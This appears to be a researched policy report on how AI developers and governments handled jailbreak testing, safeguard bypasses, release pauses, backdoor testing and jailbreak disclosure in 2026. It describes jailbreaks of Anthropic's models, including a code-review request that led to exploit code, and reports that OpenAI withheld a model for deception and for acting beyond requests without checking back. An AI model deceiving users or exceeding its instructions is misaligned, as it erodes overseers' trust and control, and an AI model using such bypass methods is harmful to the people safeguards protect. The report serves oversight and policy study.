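|---|---|
| Bug bounty, with about 100,000 attempts over 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, but two that worked on specific tasks |
| Anthropic's automated attacks, which could go back and try again after a block | 5.4% succeeded, compared with 56.6% against Opus 4.8 |
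| An outside partner's harmful requests, with and without 30 public jailbreaks | The model complied with none |
| ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits | The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs |
| UK AISI, in a brief first round of testing | Progress towards a universal jailbreak |

The 5.4 percent figure may overstate the danger, since most of the tasks were simple, such as encrypting files on a remote server. Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreaks on more realistic tasks. The ExploitBench result is slightly weaker than it looks, because the safeguards took an average of 27 turns to flag a run and an attacker might have received some help by then.

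UK AISI's result is the most worrying because the institute had so little time. The institute's testers took only hours to find a single-exchange jailbreak, according to CNAS, and later extended it to agentic tasks. Anthropic still maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which its launch announcement defines as a method that lets people use the model as if it had no safeguards. A jailbreak could be quite broad without meeting that definition.

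Anthropic aimed to make the remaining jailbreaks for Fable 5 slow and expensive enough for its monitoring to catch them before many people used them, but it didn't promise that the model would resist every attack. To support this approach, it began keeping business customers' data for 30 days, which some of them were likely to dislike.

### The order of June 12

The US government then received the Amazon researchers' report on how they had bypassed these safeguards. On June 12, three days after the release, the Commerce Department issued an export-control order barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. CNAS describes the order as the first use of export-control powers to restrict an AI model.

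Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. An export control is poorly suited to stopping a jailbreak, because the technique works regardless of the abuser's nationality. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, American abusers would have kept their access under the order.

The parties disagreed about what had happened. Anthropic first gave its account in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, and expanded that account at the end of June.

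| | Anthropic | US government | CNAS, on June 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finding | A narrow technique that exposed only routine defensive work | A jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner" | A jailbreak by researchers at Amazon and several other companies |
| Its severity | Minor, since other public models could do the same | Serious enough to threaten national security | Still contested |
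| Anthropic's response | It had received only verbal evidence from the government, and an order without specific details | The order was necessary | Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access |

Both accounts of Anthropic's response could be accurate. Anthropic may have known about the technique and not acted because it considered it harmless, while officials thought the company was ignoring a warning. Neither Anthropic nor CNAS says when Anthropic first learned of the technique, so it is hard to judge whether the company was slow.

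Anthropic's description also changed. On June 12, Anthropic wrote that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. On June 30, it added that the model had written code to exploit one of the flaws. The first description made the finding sound less serious than it was, even if weaker models could write the same code.

### Was the order justified?

Anthropic argued that if every company had to withdraw a model over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop. The evidence supports this, since UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks, which are more serious than narrow ones, in every system it had tested by 2025.

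However, the government didn't need to apply such a broad rule. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* points out that Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release publicly without safeguards. If people could easily get around those safeguards, the public version would be about as dangerous as one without them. A jailbreak of Fable 5 could therefore matter more than an equally narrow jailbreak of a weaker model.

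The disagreement is over whether the technique unlocked anything that only a Mythos-class model could do. On the published evidence, it didn't. Opus 4.8 comes close to Mythos 5 at tasks like finding flaws, and Anthropic names several older models that reproduced the results. The government has not published evidence to the contrary. But officials had to decide within days, without an agreed way to rate a jailbreak, and a technique that opens a small gap can lead to a larger one.

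Two days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the government to have legal power to block or reverse dangerous releases, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. Anthropic's objection on June 12 was to the procedure. The company wanted a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

CNAS also wanted a standing process in which the government would match its response to the jailbreak's severity. The mildest response would be to fix that one jailbreak. Stronger ones would be to redesign the safeguards, require users to prove their identity, or cut off public access. The government could also help defend the systems the jailbreak put at risk. In June, the government went almost directly to the most severe response.

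### How Fable 5 came back

On June 26 the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. This was the version with fewer safeguards, and it returned first because Anthropic knew who would be using it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that the talks had made "significant progress", according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that its researchers considered both extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). In a statement quoted by the Miami Herald, Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". No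 law had required such approval before the original release.

If attempts were independent, an abuser who made 100 would still have about a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic responds that the few replies that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker.

Tom's Hardware notes that the classifier targets the reported prompt and does not change the model's abilities, which makes the fix hard to justify whichever side was right. If Anthropic was right, the classifier blocked something harmless and made the model worse at routine coding. Blocking one known technique was also weak evidence that the safeguards would stop others, if the government was right to doubt them. CAISI's tests of the safeguards as a whole were probably better grounds for restoring access, but Anthropic gives no numbers from those tests.

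Anthropic also made commitments that apply to later releases. It promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and to provide its own technical staff to help with the testing. It said it would quickly notify officials of significant jailbreaks and let them test the fixes. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one already in use against power grids or banks, it said it would start deploying countermeasures as soon as it had confirmed the severity.

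### Blocking almost all biology instead of waiting

Anthropic's own tests suggested that the model could make an abuser much more capable in biology. The company's existing classifiers blocked a narrow set of requests about biological weapons. Before the launch, Anthropic decided that these classifiers might no longer be enough, partly because well-resourced groups might use the model for dangerous research that looks like ordinary science.

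A classifier precise enough to distinguish the two would have taken weeks or months longer, so Anthropic launched with the broad block and refined it on August 7, about eight weeks later.

A rough comparison supports releasing the model with safeguards rather than withholding it. The safeguards for all topics together affected fewer than 5 percent of sessions, so withholding the model for the same period would have affected at least 20 times as many. This counts every session equally, though, and a blocked session on a new vaccine may matter far more than an unblocked one on a spreadsheet. Anthropic planned to give some biomedical researchers access without the biology safeguards, which would mean fewer blocked sessions for the few it admitted.

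The broad classifier also had a safety advantage. Disguising a dangerous request as routine biology will usually fail if the classifier blocks routine biology too. The abuser has to hide that the request concerns biology at all, which is probably harder.

It offered no protection against someone who stole the model's parameters. Anthropic acknowledged that a determined, well-resourced state would have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's unprotected biological abilities, for example by stealing the parameters. Delaying the public release wouldn't have removed that risk either, because the model already existed.

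### Anthropic's pause in November

By November, Anthropic had paused "the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which had fallen short of the standard it thought more capable models needed. The quotation is from *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), in which the company's chief executive argues for slowing AI development enough to manage its risks. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the passage, and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also reported the pause on November 30.

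At the same time, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model, which Johnson's article conflates with the release pause. The release pause has no fixed length and lasts until the classifiers improve. It covers general release, so Anthropic could presumably still offer a paused model to vetted users.

This pause is the clearest public example of a developer holding back models because its safeguards against misuse were too weak. The passage includes neither the test results nor the standard, so outsiders can't tell how far the classifiers fell short, or whether the company found a particular jailbreak or concluded that the overall failure rate was too high. Still, Amodei says the pause delayed some launches, and a company has little reason to invent a delay that costs it revenue.

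This also differs from Anthropic's choice in June, when it covered a gap in its biology safeguards by blocking more. Anthropic may have decided that the same approach would make the newer models refuse too much. It may also have wanted more protection against jailbreaks that defeat even a broad classifier.

Between the two decisions, Anthropic released Fable 5.1. Its system card reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. If "critical" means the top level of Anthropic's severity scale, this is a weaker assurance than finding no universal jailbreak, because a universal jailbreak could score below that level. The system card also reports that the underlying model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did.

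### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI announced on September 28 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked it to do without checking back for further directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

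This decision concerned misalignment rather than abuse, so most of the options for dealing with abusers wouldn't have helped. A classifier that blocks harmful requests does little when the request is harmless and the model's behavior is the problem. Vetting users doesn't solve the problem either, because the model could deceive a trusted user as easily as a criminal. Jain said that OpenAI wanted its models to be safe inside the company as well as after release.

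Evidence that a model behaves badly on its own is also easier to collect than evidence of rare misuse. If a model often deceives people during ordinary tasks, a few thousand realistic tests should reveal it, but the same tests could miss a jailbreak that works on one prompt in a million. Withholding a model for bad conduct therefore doesn't show that the developer could detect edge-case abuse, and a model that behaves well on its own may still be easy to misuse.

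### Has a poisoning test ever decided a release?

No developer appears to have published a release decision that depended on a test for data poisoning. The closest precedents are the worst-case fine-tuning studies by OpenAI and Thinking Machines, but the companies weren't looking for backdoors that somebody had already planted.

Anthropic mentions poisoning in the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, where it assesses how models might undermine government decisions. It says that backdoors planted by outsiders are difficult to rule out, but that it has seen no successful example. Because it sees little of how governments use its models, it can't be confident that its pre-release tests are realistic enough to reveal such a backdoor. Anthropic released the models without resolving this uncertainty.

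Any developer would probably have to do that today. A jailbreak test produces a success rate or a number of hours of effort, which a company can compare with a standard. A search for an unknown trigger usually finds nothing, whether or not the model has a backdoor. A developer could more reasonably base its release decision on how it controlled its training data, but the published frameworks put much more weight on what the finished model can do.

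Backdoor tests may be more useful to governments for deciding which models to buy than for influencing which models are released. The US testing body examines foreign AI systems for backdoors and other covert behaviour. It assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, after the developer published the model's parameters on June 16, 2026. A finding at that stage could keep the model out of government offices but couldn't stop its release.

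### Who gets to test a model

That body, which most people know as CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It changed its name during 2026 and is now CAISSI, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and still has no power to demand a model from them. It also leads unclassified tests of abilities that could threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons.

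Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed frontier AI testing agreements with CAISI in May 2026 (Knowledge Hub Media, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*). On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release. The order divided the testing among several agencies instead of giving CAISI the central role. According to the Center for AI Safety, officials reportedly told CAISI a few days later to stop publishing its evaluations. If outsiders can't see the results, they have to rely on the developer's summary, as they did with CAISI's tests of Fable 5.

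Outside testers can also lose access from one release to the next. UK AISI tested Mythos 5 before its launch, but Anthropic declined to submit Mythos 5.1, which it released to approved partners on September 1, according to a Financial Times report cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Similar American organisations did get access, and British officials worried about a wider protectionist shift among US technology companies. The loss of UK AISI's testing matters particularly for finding edge-case abuse, because its testers have repeatedly found jailbreaks that others missed.

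Johnson reports that Anthropic has given some private evaluators more access, bringing in METR, SecureBio and Accenture to work inside the company with "employee-like access" to its models. Such evaluators could see problems that a company might leave out of a public report, though Anthropic chooses whom to invite.

NIST is also trying to make the results easier to compare. It has published draft guidance on measuring how much AI adds to what people can do, and is accepting comments until February 22, 2027. Agreed methods would have helped in June, when the parties could not settle how much Amazon's technique added.

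### Who can report a jailbreak after release

Someone outside these arrangements who finds a jailbreak may have nobody to tell. Barton-Cooper and Gleave compared the developers' reporting channels in August 2026.

| Developer | Reporting a jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Anyone can report cyberattack jailbreaks of Fable 5, unpaid. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, only researchers it accepts into its bounty programme |
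| OpenAI | For those weapons, only researchers it accepts into its bounty programme |
| Google DeepMind | Excluded from its programme for reporting security flaws, though users can flag an answer in the product |
| Meta | Excluded |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | Excluded from its bounty programme, which refers people to an email address |

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the SpaceXAI address. The jailbreak had produced guidance on making a chemical weapon, but he received only an automated reply. Google argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, so a disclosure programme is the wrong way to handle them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples.

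The weapons programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI require researchers to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Some secrecy is justified because abusers could use a published jailbreak until the developer fixes it. But the agreements have no time limit and can cover jailbreaks that the developer has already fixed. They also leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. As a result, a government deciding whether to intervene may hear only about jailbreaks that someone leaked or posted online.

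Fear of lawsuits may discourage developers from accepting reports, because a written warning could later help prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who raised this concern in 2024. They propose limiting secrecy to the time needed to fix the problem and allowing researchers to notify governments and other affected developers in the meantime.

Anthropic's cyber channel already comes close to this. Researchers don't have to sign a non-disclosure agreement, can publish once they agree on the timing with Anthropic, and can report the same jailbreak to other companies. The channel opened after the government forced Fable 5 offline over a report from outside the company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that this pressure, more than the severity of the risk, explains why the cyber channel is more open than the one for weapons.

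In July, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the software-security centre CERT/CC. The AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses*, produced with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, also explores how far software security practices can work for AI safeguards. A software patch can remove a flaw completely, but a new classifier usually just makes a jailbreak less likely to work, so a researcher and a developer could disagree about when a jailbreak is fixed.

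### What the law requires

Most of this testing is voluntary in the United States. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law largely lets developers choose which tests to run.

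New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes similar duties to publish a safety framework and a limit of only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could check whether a company ran the tests it promised, which readers of a published framework can't do.

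Since August 2, 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, conduct and document adversarial tests, and reduce the serious risks they find. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet these duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to use independent outside evaluators in most cases, to send regulators a report on each model, and to release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies could reach different decisions from the same red-team results.

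None of these rules requires a particular score on a jailbreak test or a search for backdoors. Amodei wants federal law to go further and require testing, audits and evaluators who work inside the companies. He has also suggested that Congress could authorize CAISSI to decide when a company has to pause. CAISSI would then need to say in advance what evidence justifies a pause, which the Commerce Department did not do before it restricted Fable 5.
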